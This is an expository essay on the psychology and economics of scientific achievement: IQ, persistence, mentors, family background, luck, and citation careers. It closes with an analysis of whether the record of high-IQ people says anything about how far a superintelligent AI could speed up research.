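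Some psychologists now divide openness into two parts, an attraction to art, beauty and fantasy, which is still called openness, and an enjoyment of abstract ideas and problems, which is called intellect. In *Openness to Experience and Intellect Differentially Predict Creative Achievement in the Arts and Sciences* (2016), Kaufman and colleagues reported that intellect predicted creative achievement in science and openness predicted it in the arts, across four samples with about 1,000 people in all. The participants listed their own achievements, few of which were major, so the result applies more to everyday creativity than to discoveries.

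Research on persistence has concentrated on "grit", a combination of perseverance and long-lasting interests that the psychologist Angela Duckworth popularized. Credé, Tynan and Harms (2017), in *Much Ado About Grit*, combined 88 samples with nearly 67,000 people. Grit correlated about .18 with academic performance, which explains about 3 percent of the variation in students' performance. It also correlated .84 with conscientiousness, so it seems to be largely a new name for a trait psychologists had measured for decades.

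A correlation of .18 is almost exactly what Terman's 1922 ratings imply, but well below what biographies of scientists suggest. It may be lower partly because questionnaires measure how hard-working someone is in general, whereas the scientists Roe interviewed worked hard at one thing.

### Adding traits or multiplying them

None of these traits is strongly related to achievement by itself, yet a few scientists achieve far more than the rest. Dean Keith Simonton has argued, most fully in *Talent and Its Development* (1999), that both facts make sense if the effects of the traits multiply instead of adding up.

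Suppose that ability, interest and persistence each have an average value of 1. These two invented people have the same total.

| | Ability | Interest | Persistence | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Brilliant but gives up easily | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| Fairly strong in everything | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

In an additive model, the brilliant person and the all-rounder are equally productive. In a multiplicative model, the all-rounder produces 12 times as much because the brilliant person's lack of persistence cancels the advantage of high ability.

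William Shockley, the laureate whom Terman had rejected as a child, proposed a model like this in 1957. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, he tried to explain why some scientists published far more papers than their colleagues. He listed eight things a scientist must do to publish, from thinking of a good problem to making the changes a referee wants. If one scientist is 50 percent better than another at each of the eight, the better one will publish 1.5⁸, or about 25, times as many papers.

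Multiplying factors together also produces very unequal results among fairly similar people. Suppose eight factors vary independently, each with a spread of about 30 percent around its typical value.

| | Factors add | Factors multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a person at the top 1 percent mark, compared with the median | 1.3 times | 7 times |
| Share of all output from the top 10 percent of people | 12% | 33% |

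Actual scientific output looks much more like the last column. Grant money was even more concentrated in SMPY's top group, where seven of 320 people received most of it.

However, unequal output does not prove that traits multiply. A scientist who wins one grant can hire students and get better data, which makes the next grant easier to win. This would produce a few very successful people even if all the applicants had started alike, and differences in luck can do the same.

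A more direct test is whether motivation helps able people more than others, as it would if the effects of ability and motivation multiplied rather than added. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability and Motivation on Performance*, Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2018) pooled studies that had measured both. The additive effects accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in job performance that ability and motivation explained together, and the interaction accounted for only about 9 percent. Even where the two did interact, ability did not consistently matter more for motivated people.

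That is a serious problem for the multiplicative model as a description of ordinary work. But supervisors usually rate job performance on a short scale, where an employee ten times as good as the others gets the same top mark as one who is twice as good. Such a scale would hide most of the effect. The disagreement is also partly about units, because if ability and persistence multiply a scientist's number of papers, they add to the logarithm of that number. The earlier Nobel model is multiplicative in this sense, since every IQ point multiplies the chance of a prize by the same factor.

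The data favour a model in which the effects of different traits add together for ordinary jobs, and one closer to multiplication for scientific output. Simonton's stronger claim, that a very low value on one trait cancels all the others, has less direct support. It clearly holds in the extreme case, since someone who never does physics will not win a prize for it. Lubinski and his colleagues also believe it holds at the highest levels of science. *Mathematically Precocious Youth at Maturity* (2014) attributes the rarity of outstanding scientific work to the need for exceptional ability, scientific interests and values, and the passion and resources to work for long periods, often alone. In *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, Lubinski and Benbow describe a promising combination for science that includes spatial ability, an interest in investigation and theoretical values.

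Suppose major scientific work requires someone to be in the top 1 percent in ability and the top 10 percent in each of interest, persistence and opportunity. If the four are unrelated, only 1 in 1,000 of the people with enough ability will have the other three. In practice the four probably go together somewhat, which would raise the share. But no unknown extra factor is needed to explain why almost no one with a very high IQ does major work.

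### Why IQ looks unimportant among high scorers

Studies of very able people often find that persistence or interests predict success and that IQ barely does. This is partly a statistical effect called restricted range. When a researcher picks only high scorers, their IQs hardly differ, so IQ can't explain much of the difference in their achievement.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let *r* be the correlation between IQ and achievement in the whole population, and let *u* be the standard deviation of IQ in the selected group divided by that in the population. If the relationship is a straight line, the correlation within the group is

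*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If IQ is normally distributed, its standard deviation among people with IQs of 130 or more is about 5 points instead of 15, a ratio (*u*) of about 0.34. A correlation of .5 between IQ and another measure in the whole population then shrinks to .19 in this group.

Selecting people for high IQ weakens the correlation between IQ and achievement but strengthens the correlation between persistence and achievement. Suppose persistence correlates .3 with achievement in the population and is unrelated to IQ. The selected people vary in persistence as much as everyone else but vary much less in IQ, so IQ accounts for less of the difference in their achievement.

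| Correlation with achievement | Whole population | People with IQs of 130 or more |
|---|---|---|
| IQ | .50 | .19 |
| Persistence | .30 | .34 |

A researcher who studied only the second group would conclude that persistence matters nearly twice as much as IQ, although in this example the reverse is true in the whole population and the traits themselves are the same. In practice IQ would look even weaker, because the typical error in an IQ score, 3 to 5 points, is almost as large as the real differences within such a narrow group.

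This applies to McCabe's graduate students. Their universities had chosen them partly by GRE scores, and the test's ceiling then hid many of the remaining differences. It also applies to Terman's A and C men, nearly all of whom had scored at least 135. The 5-point IQ gap between the two groups is small on the ordinary scale, but relative to the narrow spread of their scores it was about as large as the gap in will power.

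Harder tests and rarer outcomes can reveal differences among people of high ability. SMPY used both and found clear differences between the top and bottom quarters of the top 1 percent. Lubinski, in *Education, intelligence, placement, and selection*, cites a 1928 report by Hollingworth and Cobb on two groups of eight-year-olds, with IQs near 145 and 165, matched for sex, ethnicity and family circumstances. Over the next three years the higher-IQ group learned considerably more, and the gap would have been wider if the achievement tests had included enough hard questions.

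Restricted range is sometimes given too much weight as an explanation for weak correlations between IQ and achievement among high scorers. The correction for it assumes that the straight-line relationship in the general population continues at the same slope among the ablest people, which believers in a threshold deny. A weak correlation among high scorers would be expected whether or not IQ still matters at that level, so by itself it doesn't support either side.

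The same effect can also hide the importance of effort. All of Roe's scientists had worked long hours for decades, so their hours would probably not have predicted which of them would win a Nobel Prize. A researcher could have concluded from this, just as wrongly, that hard work has little to do with success in science.

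## Training, mentors, family background and luck

A career in science depends on other people and on luck, as well as on the scientist's own ability, interests and long hours. Someone has to teach the scientist how to do research, the family has to manage without the scientist's income during years of study, and the chosen problem has to turn out to have an answer. Researchers have studied all of these, mostly by starting from laureates or inventors and looking back.

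### Laureates who trained under laureates

In *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman traced the careers of the 92 Nobel laureates who had done their prize-winning research in the United States up to 1972, and interviewed 41 of them. She found that 48 of the 92 had worked as students or junior colleagues under another laureate. The physicist Ernest Rutherford mentored 11 future winners.

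Laureates supervise a tiny share of all young scientists, so the 52 percent of laureates who trained under another laureate is far more than chance would produce. But that figure starts from the winners, so it leaves out the laureates' other students. If the 48 winners had come from a hypothetical 1,200 trainees, 1 trainee in 25 would have won.

Zuckerman thought that these mentors taught skills that textbooks don't, such as how to pick a problem. But mentors at famous laboratories can also choose the best of many applicants, and according to *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis*, most of Zuckerman's laureates had been selective about whom they worked for, usually before either person had won the prize. If the ablest students work with the ablest teachers, those teachers' students will win more prizes even if the teaching adds nothing.

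Academic family trees are even weaker evidence. Tol (2024) reports in *The Nobel family* that 696 of 727 laureates belong to a single tree, and that 668 of them descend from Emmanuel Stupanus, a seventeenth-century professor at Basel. A tree that old probably includes a large share of all living scientists.

The best attempt to separate the effects of teaching and selection is *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020), which used records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. It grouped mentors who matched on 11 measures, including discipline, citations, number of students and university rank, up to the year one of them won their first prize. It then compared their students, including the future prizewinner's students only if they had graduated before the prize. Since the mentors looked equally good at the time,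 they should have attracted equally good students.

Students of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely as other students to win a scientific prize. The figure fell to 2.1 after Ma and colleagues allowed for differences such as the student's citations and university. The prizewinners' students were also 1.4 times as likely to enter the National Academy of Sciences. Students did best when they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote few of their papers with the mentor, so they were not simply continuing a successful project.

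Students of matched mentors may still differ in IQ. In the middle version of the earlier Nobel model, each IQ point raises the chance of a prize by 22 percent. If IQ had as strong an effect on the prizes in this study, an average advantage of four points among the future prizewinners' students would be enough to double their chance of a prize. Ma and colleagues compared IQ scores for a sample of students, using data from Mensa, a society for people in the top 2 percent, and found no significant difference. But with a standard deviation of 10 points in each group, reliably detecting a four-point gap takes about 100 students per group.

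The future prizewinners' students were cited less than the other mentors' students for about the first ten years of their careers, 28 times a year against 37, and then overtook them. Ma and colleagues consider this a sign that their comparison is conservative. It could equally mean that students who liked slow, ambitious problems had sought out mentors who worked on them.

The figure of 2.1 could also be too low, because a student's citations partly result from good training, and controlling for them removes some of the effect being measured. Some of the benefit may be recognition instead of skill. Ma and Uzzi (2018), in *The Scientific Prize Network Predicts Who Pushes the Boundaries of Science*, found that academic ancestry matters most for a scientist's entry into the circle of prizewinners, and co-authors matter more later. Only random assignment of students to mentors would settle how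 much the teaching contributes, and such an experiment is unlikely.

### The families of Nobel laureates

In *Access to Opportunity in the Sciences*, Novosad, Asher and colleagues (2024) looked up the occupations of the fathers of 715 of the 739 people who won a Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry, medicine or economics between 1901 and 2023. They used American census data to give each father the average income and education ranks of his occupation at the time.

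The average laureate's father was at the 87th percentile for income and the 90th for education. Sixty-seven percent of the fathers were in the top tenth by income, and 75 percent by education. Professors, physicians and scientists were at least 100 times as common among the fathers as in the population, while business owners were only 2.5 times as common.

The average income rank of laureates' families fell from the 92nd percentile in 1901 to the 85th today. An average of 92 would result from drawing laureates evenly from the top 16 percent of families, and 85 from the top 30 percent, so Novosad and colleagues write that access has roughly doubled. At that pace, laureates' families would resemble the general population in about 600 years. *The Missing Scientists* (Wu, 2026) reports the same main figures from a December 2025 revision of the paper.

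When Novosad and colleagues ranked the fathers against everyone in the world, the average was the 95th percentile. It has fallen by only 2 points since 1901, which could be chance. Similarly, IMO contestants from poorer countries publish less than equally high scorers from rich ones.

Novosad and colleagues assume that with equal opportunity, the average laureate would come from a family at the 50th percentile, and infer that more than three-quarters of children with the greatest scientific talent never get to use it. This benchmark is too low if ability runs in families. The correlation between parents' status and children's IQ is usually estimated at around .3. Adding this correlation to the earlier Nobel model gives an estimate of what families laureates would come from if family mattered *only* through the child's IQ.

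| | Average family rank | Share from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| IQ makes no difference | 50 | 10% |
| Laureates average 130 | 66 | 25% |
| Laureates average 145 | 74 | 35% |
| Laureates average 160 | 80 | 47% |
| Actual laureates, by father's income | 87 | 67% |

In the middle version, IQ accounts for a little under half of the excess from the top tenth. The rest would come from other things families provide, such as money, schooling, encouragement and an example of what a scientist does, and possibly from inherited interests. Good homes and schools also produce part of the .3 correlation, so the share explained by IQ is not all genetic.

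Novosad and colleagues give reasons to doubt that genetics explains much. The most convincing is that genes cannot plausibly account for the gap between countries or for the long exclusion of women from science. The average rank has also fallen faster than genes could change, which shows that barriers used to matter but not how large the remaining ones are.

The fathers of female laureates averaged the 91st percentile, compared with the 87th for the fathers of male laureates. This is what one would expect if women needed more family support to get as far, but the sample includes only 28 women with known fathers.

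### Inventors in the United States and Finland

There are too few laureates to compare test scores with family background, so economists have studied inventors, whom they can count across whole populations.

Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half. Primary school test scores, available for some of the children, explained less than a third of this gap. A test at that age is a noisy measure of later ability, so ability probably explains more of the gap than the scores do. But rich children's scores also reflect some of the benefits of a rich home.

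Growing up among inventors also mattered. Children whose family or neighbours held many patents in one technology were more likely to patent in that technology, and female inventors had a particular influence on girls. A general advantage such as better schools is unlikely to explain such a specific pattern. Bell and colleagues found that women and people from poorer families were as underrepresented among inventors of highly cited patents as among inventors in general. They conclude that there are many "lost Einsteins", though even a highly cited patent is a far smaller achievement than the theory of relativity.

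Finland has better test data because its army gives conscripts an IQ test. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) combined those scores with patents and family records. As quoted in a Marginal Revolution post of the same name (2017), IQ accounted for 66 percent of the variation the model could explain in who becomes an inventor, and parents' education for 16 percent. For doctors and lawyers, parents' education accounted for the largest share, at 40 and 53 percent.

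The American and Finnish results can both be right because they come from studies of different questions. Bell and colleagues asked why rich children invent more than poor ones, while Aghion and colleagues asked what distinguishes inventors from everyone else. IQ can be the best single predictor of who invents and still explain only part of the gap in invention between rich and poor.

The Finnish percentages are also hard to interpret because they are shares of the variation the model explains, which may be very little of the total variation in who invents. They also depend on what else is in the model. In an earlier draft, *Living the American Dream in Finland* (2016), the inventor's own education accounted for 81.7 percent of the explained variation and IQ for only 16.8 percent. Clever people stay in education longer, so when a model includes education, some of the effect of IQ is counted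 as an effect of education.

A comparison of brothers close in age is more convincing, because it removes most differences between families. The brother with the higher IQ was still more likely to become an inventor. Terman wanted to do a similar sibling study but could not afford it. Aghion and colleagues also found that a high IQ raised the chance of becoming an inventor more for sons of richer fathers than for sons of poorer ones, which suggests that some bright sons of poorer fathers could have become inventors but did not.

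In *Parental Education and Invention*, a follow-up study of 1.45 million Finns, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023) found that much of the apparent effect of parental income was due to the parents' education. This helps explain why Finland still has a class gap in invention despite its cheap university places and modest inequality.

### The women in Terman's study

The girls in Terman's study graduated from college almost as often as the boys. But in Terman and Oden's 1950s follow-up, when the group was about 40, 86 percent of the men had professional or managerial jobs, while fewer than half of the women had any paid work.

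| Occupation | Share of the employed women |
|---|---|
| School teaching, nursing, social work, library work | 37% |
| Secretarial and other office work | 20% |
| Law, medicine, college teaching, science and similar professions | 11% |

If just under half of the women had jobs, about 1 in 20 of all the women in the group worked in one of the higher professions. Childhood scores of 170 or more were associated with more professional careers among the men but not among the women.

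Terman attributed the gifted women's lower career achievement to motivation and limited opportunity, not ability. The two causes are hard to separate, since few girls in the 1920s would have aspired to careers that universities and employers barely allowed them. Among women in the top 1 percent of ability, 5 percent earned doctorates in Project Talent and 24 percent did in the later SMPY. Ability cannot have changed that fast, so about four-fifths of the Project Talent women who could have earned doctorates did not.

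### When a scientist's best paper arrives

Two scientists with the same ability, family and mentor can still have very different careers, because one paper succeeds and another does not. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied this in thousands of careers in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), judging each paper by its citations in the first ten years. They found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. The physicist Frank Wilczek won the Nobel Prize for his first published paper, while the chemist John Fenn won for work he did after Yale had forced him to retire.

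Most scientists publish their most cited paper in their first 20 years, but only because they publish most of their papers then. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the papers within each career, the pattern stayed the same.

The order of the papers is random, but some scientists are consistently cited more than others. Sinatra and colleagues therefore model the citations of a paper as

citations = *Q* × *p*,

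where *Q* is a number that stays fixed for each scientist and *p* is drawn afresh for each paper from the same distribution for everyone. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of *p* was 0.93 and that of *Q* was 0.21, so the random part made up about 82 percent of the variation between papers. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, used a larger database and found between 52 and 56 percent, depending on the scientific field.

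Both papers call *p* luck, but it covers everything that varies among one scientist's papers, including the choice of problem and co-authors. *Q* is calculated from citations a scientist has already received, so it also reflects training, laboratory and reputation, and is not a measure of IQ.

The 2016 figures give a rough idea of what we would learn from knowing a scientist's *Q* exactly. The table assumes a typical career of 28 papers.

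| Scientist's *Q* | Chance of a paper with 200 citations in ten years | Chance of a paper with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 in 200 | 1 in 460,000 |
| Top 1 percent | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 3 | 1 in 140 |

The last column extrapolates far beyond most of the data, and the best scientists usually publish more than 28 papers. Still, as in the earlier results on IQ, a high *Q* greatly improves the odds, but even a scientist in the top 1 in 10,000 would probably not write a paper with 1,000 citations. A discovery worth a Nobel is rarer still. Nobody can know a person's *Q* at 13, either, before they have published any papers.

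Later studies found that the timing of a person's best work is somewhat less random than this. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 American academics for five years before and after tenure and found that their most cited paper tended to come before tenure, when their jobs depended on it. Among researchers outside the tenure system, the random pattern held. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) found that a person's best works tend to come close together, though the streak can start at any time. Neither finding helps predict who will make a discovery.

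*Q* may not measure anything about the scientist. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that if researchers often copy references from one another's papers, already well-cited authors collect more citations by chance, and a model in which all scientists are equally talented could fit the same data. If so, a scientist's personal traits would predict even less of their success.

### How much these factors could explain

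In the middle version of the Nobel model, a person with an IQ of 145 has a 1 in 11,000 chance of winning a science prize. From the studies above, we can make a generous estimate of how much having every advantage would improve those odds.

Families in the top tenth supply 67 percent of laureates rather than the 35 percent expected from IQ, so an able child from such a family has about 1.9 times the average chance. The factor from the mentor study is 2.1. Women have won about 4 percent of the prizes. If they had done major work at the same rate as men, there would have been about 1.9 times as much of it. The product of these three factors is nearly 8, which would raise the chance from 1 in 11,000 to about 1 in 1,500.

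That estimate is almost certainly too high. It treats every association as a cause and counts some advantages twice, since children of professors probably find good mentors more easily. The number of prizes is also fixed, so the figures are for how many people would do prize-worthy work, not how many would win. Even at that rate, 1,499 out of 1,500 people with an IQ of 145 and all of these advantages would not do such work. Lack of opportunity prevents a lot of good science, but it explains only a small part of why most high scorers never make a major discovery.

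There is no comparable estimate for luck, because nobody has measured *Q* and IQ in the same people. No study has followed a group with known scores, families, mentors and working hours through to major achievement either. Finland's registers come closest, since they link IQ scores to parents' education and patents for most men in the country. But Finland has had only two laureates in the natural sciences, which is far too few for a comparison.

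## Whether the record of high-IQ people limits what a superintelligence could do

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a machine better than itself, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Writers now usually call such a system a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No superintelligence exists to study, and people with very high IQs are the nearest substitute. Writers have used their record to argue both that a superintelligence would transform the world and that it would not.

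### Chollet's argument

François Chollet, the engineer who created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, made the sceptical case in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. His argument about high-IQ people has four steps:

1. If the brain decided how well someone solves problems, people with IQs far above the normal range would solve problems that others thought unsolvable, and would have power to match.
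2. They do not. Chollet sees no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is likelier to have a great impact in a field than someone with an IQ of 130.
3. Something else must set the limit. Chollet thinks it is the environment, which includes education, tools, other people and the problems someone happens to meet.
4. An AI with a superhuman brain would face the same environment, so it would probably achieve no more than a clever person does.

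Chollet repeated the third step about two years later in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *François Chollet*, saying that brain performance is not what limits the achievements of very smart people.

### Do people with an IQ of 170 achieve no more?

Chollet expects exceptional IQs to bring "proportionally exceptional" attainment, but IQ has no unit, so nobody can say what level of achievement would be proportional to a score of 170.

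The weaker claim, that an IQ of 170 brings no more impact than one of 130, conflicts with the evidence from SMPY and the IMO, where achievement kept rising with scores. Chollet could fairly answer that no study has compared the major achievements of people at these two levels. On a normal curve, about 1 person in 650,000 scores 170 or more, or some 12,000 people worldwide, and ordinary tests cannot identify them.

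Chollet sees brilliant people leading ordinary lives and famous people with lower scores, but he would see the same even if IQ mattered enormously. In the middle version of the earlier Nobel model, someone with an IQ of 170 is about 3,000 times as likely to win a science prize as someone with 130, yet 74 out of 75 people with an IQ of 170 never win one. Only about 5 percent of laureates would have an IQ of 170 or more, because people above 130 outnumber people above 170 by roughly 15,000 to 1.

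The best-known case is William James Sidis, a child prodigy who entered Harvard at 11 and spent much of his adult life in clerical jobs. The computer scientist Boaz (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, mentions Sidis when he agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence on history. Sidis's life shows that a brilliant mind is not sufficient for major achievement, but a single case can't show how often brilliant people achieve it.

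Chollet also suggests that very high IQs are associated with certain mental illnesses, as if the brain were nearing a limit. Brown, Wai and Chabris found no consistent evidence in their data that very high ability is harmful.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects mainly to inferring the limits of machines from the record of people. Einstein did not have a brain 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster, and Yudkowsky argues that he could not have had much mental machinery that other people lack. If an ability needed ten genetic parts and half the population carried each one, only about 1 person in 1,000 would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour any of the parts. Complex abilities therefore tend to be common to a whole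 species, and individuals differ in how well the shared parts work.

If human beings occupy only a tiny region of the range of possible minds, the careers of the cleverest people reveal little about minds outside that region. Yudkowsky asks why Chollet's reasoning would not also prove that humans can do no more than chimpanzees, since the smartest chimpanzees have never built a rocket.

His other example is Go. He writes that no human could have reinvented its strategy alone and then beaten the world's best players. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind, started from the rules and did it in three days by playing against itself.

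These examples refute Chollet's fourth step as a general rule, because in both, the best performance within one group did not limit the next group. They are much weaker evidence of what a superintelligence would do.

The gap between chimpanzees and humans has several causes. Human brains are about three times as large, but humans also have language and pass on what they learn. *Homo sapiens* had much the same brain for about 200,000 years before anyone built a rocket. Chollet stresses the role of culture when he writes that a smart human raised in the jungle "is but a hairless ape". Yudkowsky can reply that chimpanzees had the same 200,000 years and accumulated almost nothing, so the capacity to build up a culture must come from the brain. That seems right. Still, a comparison of two species cannot show whether the next increase in brainpower would bring an equally large gain or a much smaller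 one.

Go is unusually well suited to fast learning. The rules are complete, the winner is clear as soon as a game ends, and a game takes a computer very little time. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days of training. If each game had been a day-long laboratory experiment, 1,000 laboratories would have needed about 13 years to run them all. The program also didn't need a mentor, a grant or anyone's permission. Its success is good evidence that human knowledge in a field can be far from the best possible, and that a machine can surpass it without human teachers when practice takes little time and few resources. Parts of mathematics resemble Go in this way because a computer can check a formal proof, but medicine does not.

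### How wide the human range is

If human minds differ as little as Yudkowsky thinks, a machine that reached the level of an ordinary person should pass the best human soon afterwards. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI, says in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* that he found this argument convincing until he saw data collected by the researcher Katja Grace. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs also improved fairly gradually until AlphaGo, which was a large jump.

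Grace thinks small genetic differences can produce large differences in performance. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, and breaking a random part of a machine can make it work much worse, even if the machine was very hard to design. People could therefore differ little in design but widely in ability.

Alexander finds this incomplete and suggests a bolder possibility: humans may be so far beyond other animals that there is room for an enormous spread in intelligence among humans. As a very rough check, he compares brain volumes. They ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in one sample of 46 men, while a chimpanzee's is 275 to 500. The gap between the largest and smallest men's brains is nearly as large as the gap between the smallest man's and the largest chimpanzee's. However, volume is a poor measure of intelligence, and the sample is tiny.

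If the gap between an average person and Einstein is large, ability matters a great deal among people, which contradicts the second step of Chollet's argument. A large gap does, however, weaken the idea that a machine must pass through the human range in a few days.

### The same data as evidence of steep returns

Writers on embryo selection, which may one day let parents choose among embryos by predicted intelligence, read the high-IQ studies in the opposite way from Chollet. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, point out that people in the top 1 in 10,000 of ability held tenure at research universities at a far higher rate than the general population. If achievement rises that steeply with ability, a modest increase in everyone's ability should produce many more scientists.

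Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most 9 IQ points. If a group's average rose by 9 points, the share above 145 would go from 1 in 740 to about 1 in 120. Under the Nobel model, the group would have 3 times as many people capable of prize-winning work if laureates average 130, and 11 times as many if they average 160. Shulman and Bostrom still expect the effect of embryo selection over the next 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic. They expect very large changes only if laboratories learn to make eggs and sperm from stem cells.

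Steve Hsu goes much further. Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, concludes from SMPY and from Roe's tests that returns to ability "seem to be positive well into the far tail". He then estimates how far the tail could go:

- About 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, and each has a small effect that adds to the others.
- One standard deviation of intelligence corresponds to about √10,000, or 100, favourable variants.
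- John von Neumann, the mathematician whom several Nobel laureates considered the quickest mind they had met, was perhaps 6 standard deviations above average, which would mean 600 extra favourable variants.
- Someone with nearly all 10,000 would be about 100 standard deviations above average.

As Hsu says, the last step leaves out how common each variant is. His worked example accounts for this by assuming that an average person carries 1,000 unfavourable variants and someone 3 standard deviations above average carries 900, so one standard deviation is worth about 33 variants. Removing all 1,000 would therefore raise the average person by about 30 standard deviations, not 100. That would still be far beyond von Neumann, if the effects kept adding up in a person so unlike anyone who has lived.

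Chollet and Hsu largely agree about the data, but Chollet emphasizes that only a tiny share of high scorers do great things, while Hsu emphasizes that high scorers are much more likely to do them than other people. Both figures are about humans, so they don't measure what a mind outside the human range could do.

### What an IQ of 1,000 would mean

People who repeat Hsu's estimate often convert it to an IQ of about 1,000. Taken literally, 100 standard deviations above the mean would be an IQ of 1,600, and the corrected figure of 30 would be 550. One critic complains in *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) that Hsu has no idea what such a number means.

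The complaint is fair, because an IQ is a rank among people. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and on a normal curve the ablest of them would be about 6.7 standard deviations above average, with an IQ of about 200. No one who has ever lived would rank high enough for a higher score. An IQ of 1,600 would belong to one person in a number with more than 2,000 zeros. Hsu accepts part of this, writing in Nautilus that such ability, "whatever it means", would far exceed that of everyone who has ever lived.

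He supports his estimate with examples from farm animals and crops. Breeders have raised the oil content of maize until the gap between their high and low strains is about 32 times the original standard deviation, and hens that once laid an egg a month now lay almost one a day. But oil can be weighed and eggs can be counted, even in a strain that has never existed before. IQ scores come only from comparison with people, so an IQ test can't measure a new kind of mind in the same way.

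Because of the same gap, we can't extrapolate the slope of achievement either. Suppose each IQ point raises a person's scientific output by 22 percent, at least up to 160, as in the middle version of the Nobel model. Three ways of extending that trend above 160 fit the human data equally well.

| Imagined score | Growth of 22% a point continues | Each point adds as much as at 160 | Gains stop at 160 |
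|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 160 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 200 | 60,000 | 180 | 20 |
| 250 | 1.3 billion | 380 | 20 |

Almost nobody scores above 160, and tests distinguish poorly among those who do, so human records can't show whether a superintelligence would cure every disease or only be a rather good research assistant. People who expect either outcome can cite the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY).

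Lev Landau, a Soviet physicist who won the Nobel Prize, ranked theorists in classes, each with ten times the impact of the next. Hsu's Nautilus article *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* opens with this scale. Einstein scored 0.5 and Landau eventually gave himself a 2, which puts Einstein's impact at about 32 times Landau's. The scale ranks physicists by achievement, so it doesn't measure how much more able Einstein was.

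Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that any single scale could rank different kinds of minds. Building one would require listing every kind of task and deciding how much each should count, and another equally sensible set of weights would produce a different ranking. They write that IQ tests at best track one kind of ability in one species. Language models already score above the human average on such tests, but this does not show that they have the other abilities that high-scoring people tend to have.

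Their objection weakens the case for the number 1,000 more than the idea of superintelligence. A system that beat the best humans at every task would come out ahead however the tasks were weighted. The weights matter only if the system is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be.

### Human limits that copying would remove

Chollet imagined his superhuman AI "dropped into a human body", which would limit it to one life, one set of working hours and one career. Most of what holds back people with high IQ scores depends on those conditions.

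| What limits people | For an AI system that its owners can copy |
|---|---|
| Many able people prefer law, business or leisure to science | Developers choose the work, if training gives the system the goals they intend |
| Even future scientific leaders worked about 57 hours a week in their mid-thirties | It can run all 168 hours |
| Each scientist needs some 25 years of growing up and education | Training happens once, and every copy has the result |
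| Poor families, bad schools and exclusion keep talented children out | Every copy starts with the same knowledge, though computing power may be scarce |
| One career contains only a few dozen attempts at a great discovery | Many copies can make many attempts |

In reply to Chollet's remark that scientists need ever longer educations, Yudkowsky writes that each new human has to start from nothing, while an AI can copy what another AI has learned.

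Copying a scientist raises the chance that at least one copy succeeds, even though no copy is cleverer than the original, because success depends partly on luck. In the model of Sinatra and colleagues, a scientist in the top 1 in 10,000 has a 1 in 140 chance of ever writing a paper that gathers 1,000 citations in ten years. A thousand copies of that scientist, working independently, should write about seven such papers, though nearly all the copies would write none. This argument is stronger than the extrapolations because it doesn't assume anything about what lies beyond an IQ of 160. Boaz uses a version of it against Chollet, arguing that more people of merely average ability, running faster, would speed up scientific discovery.

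Identical copies of a superintelligence may choose the same problems and make the same mistakes, in which case a thousand attempts would be worth little more than one. Human scientists differ in background, training and stubbornness, so they try different problems and approaches. Developers could vary the copies' instructions or training, but nobody knows how much variety that would produce.

Adding more minds also helps less with problems that need one deep line of thought. Yudkowsky cites the 1999 game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online with the help of four chess masters. He attributes their loss to the slowness of human speech and expects machines to combine their thinking much better. That is plausible, but he offers no test of it, and the game is some evidence against the idea that a million ordinary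 minds add up to a great one.

### Limits that would remain

A copied scientist would still have to wait for experiments. If a share *s* of research is thinking and a machine does that part *k* times as fast, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

| Share of research time that is thinking | Overall speed-up if thinking becomes 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
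| 98% | 48 times |
| 99.9% | 500 times |

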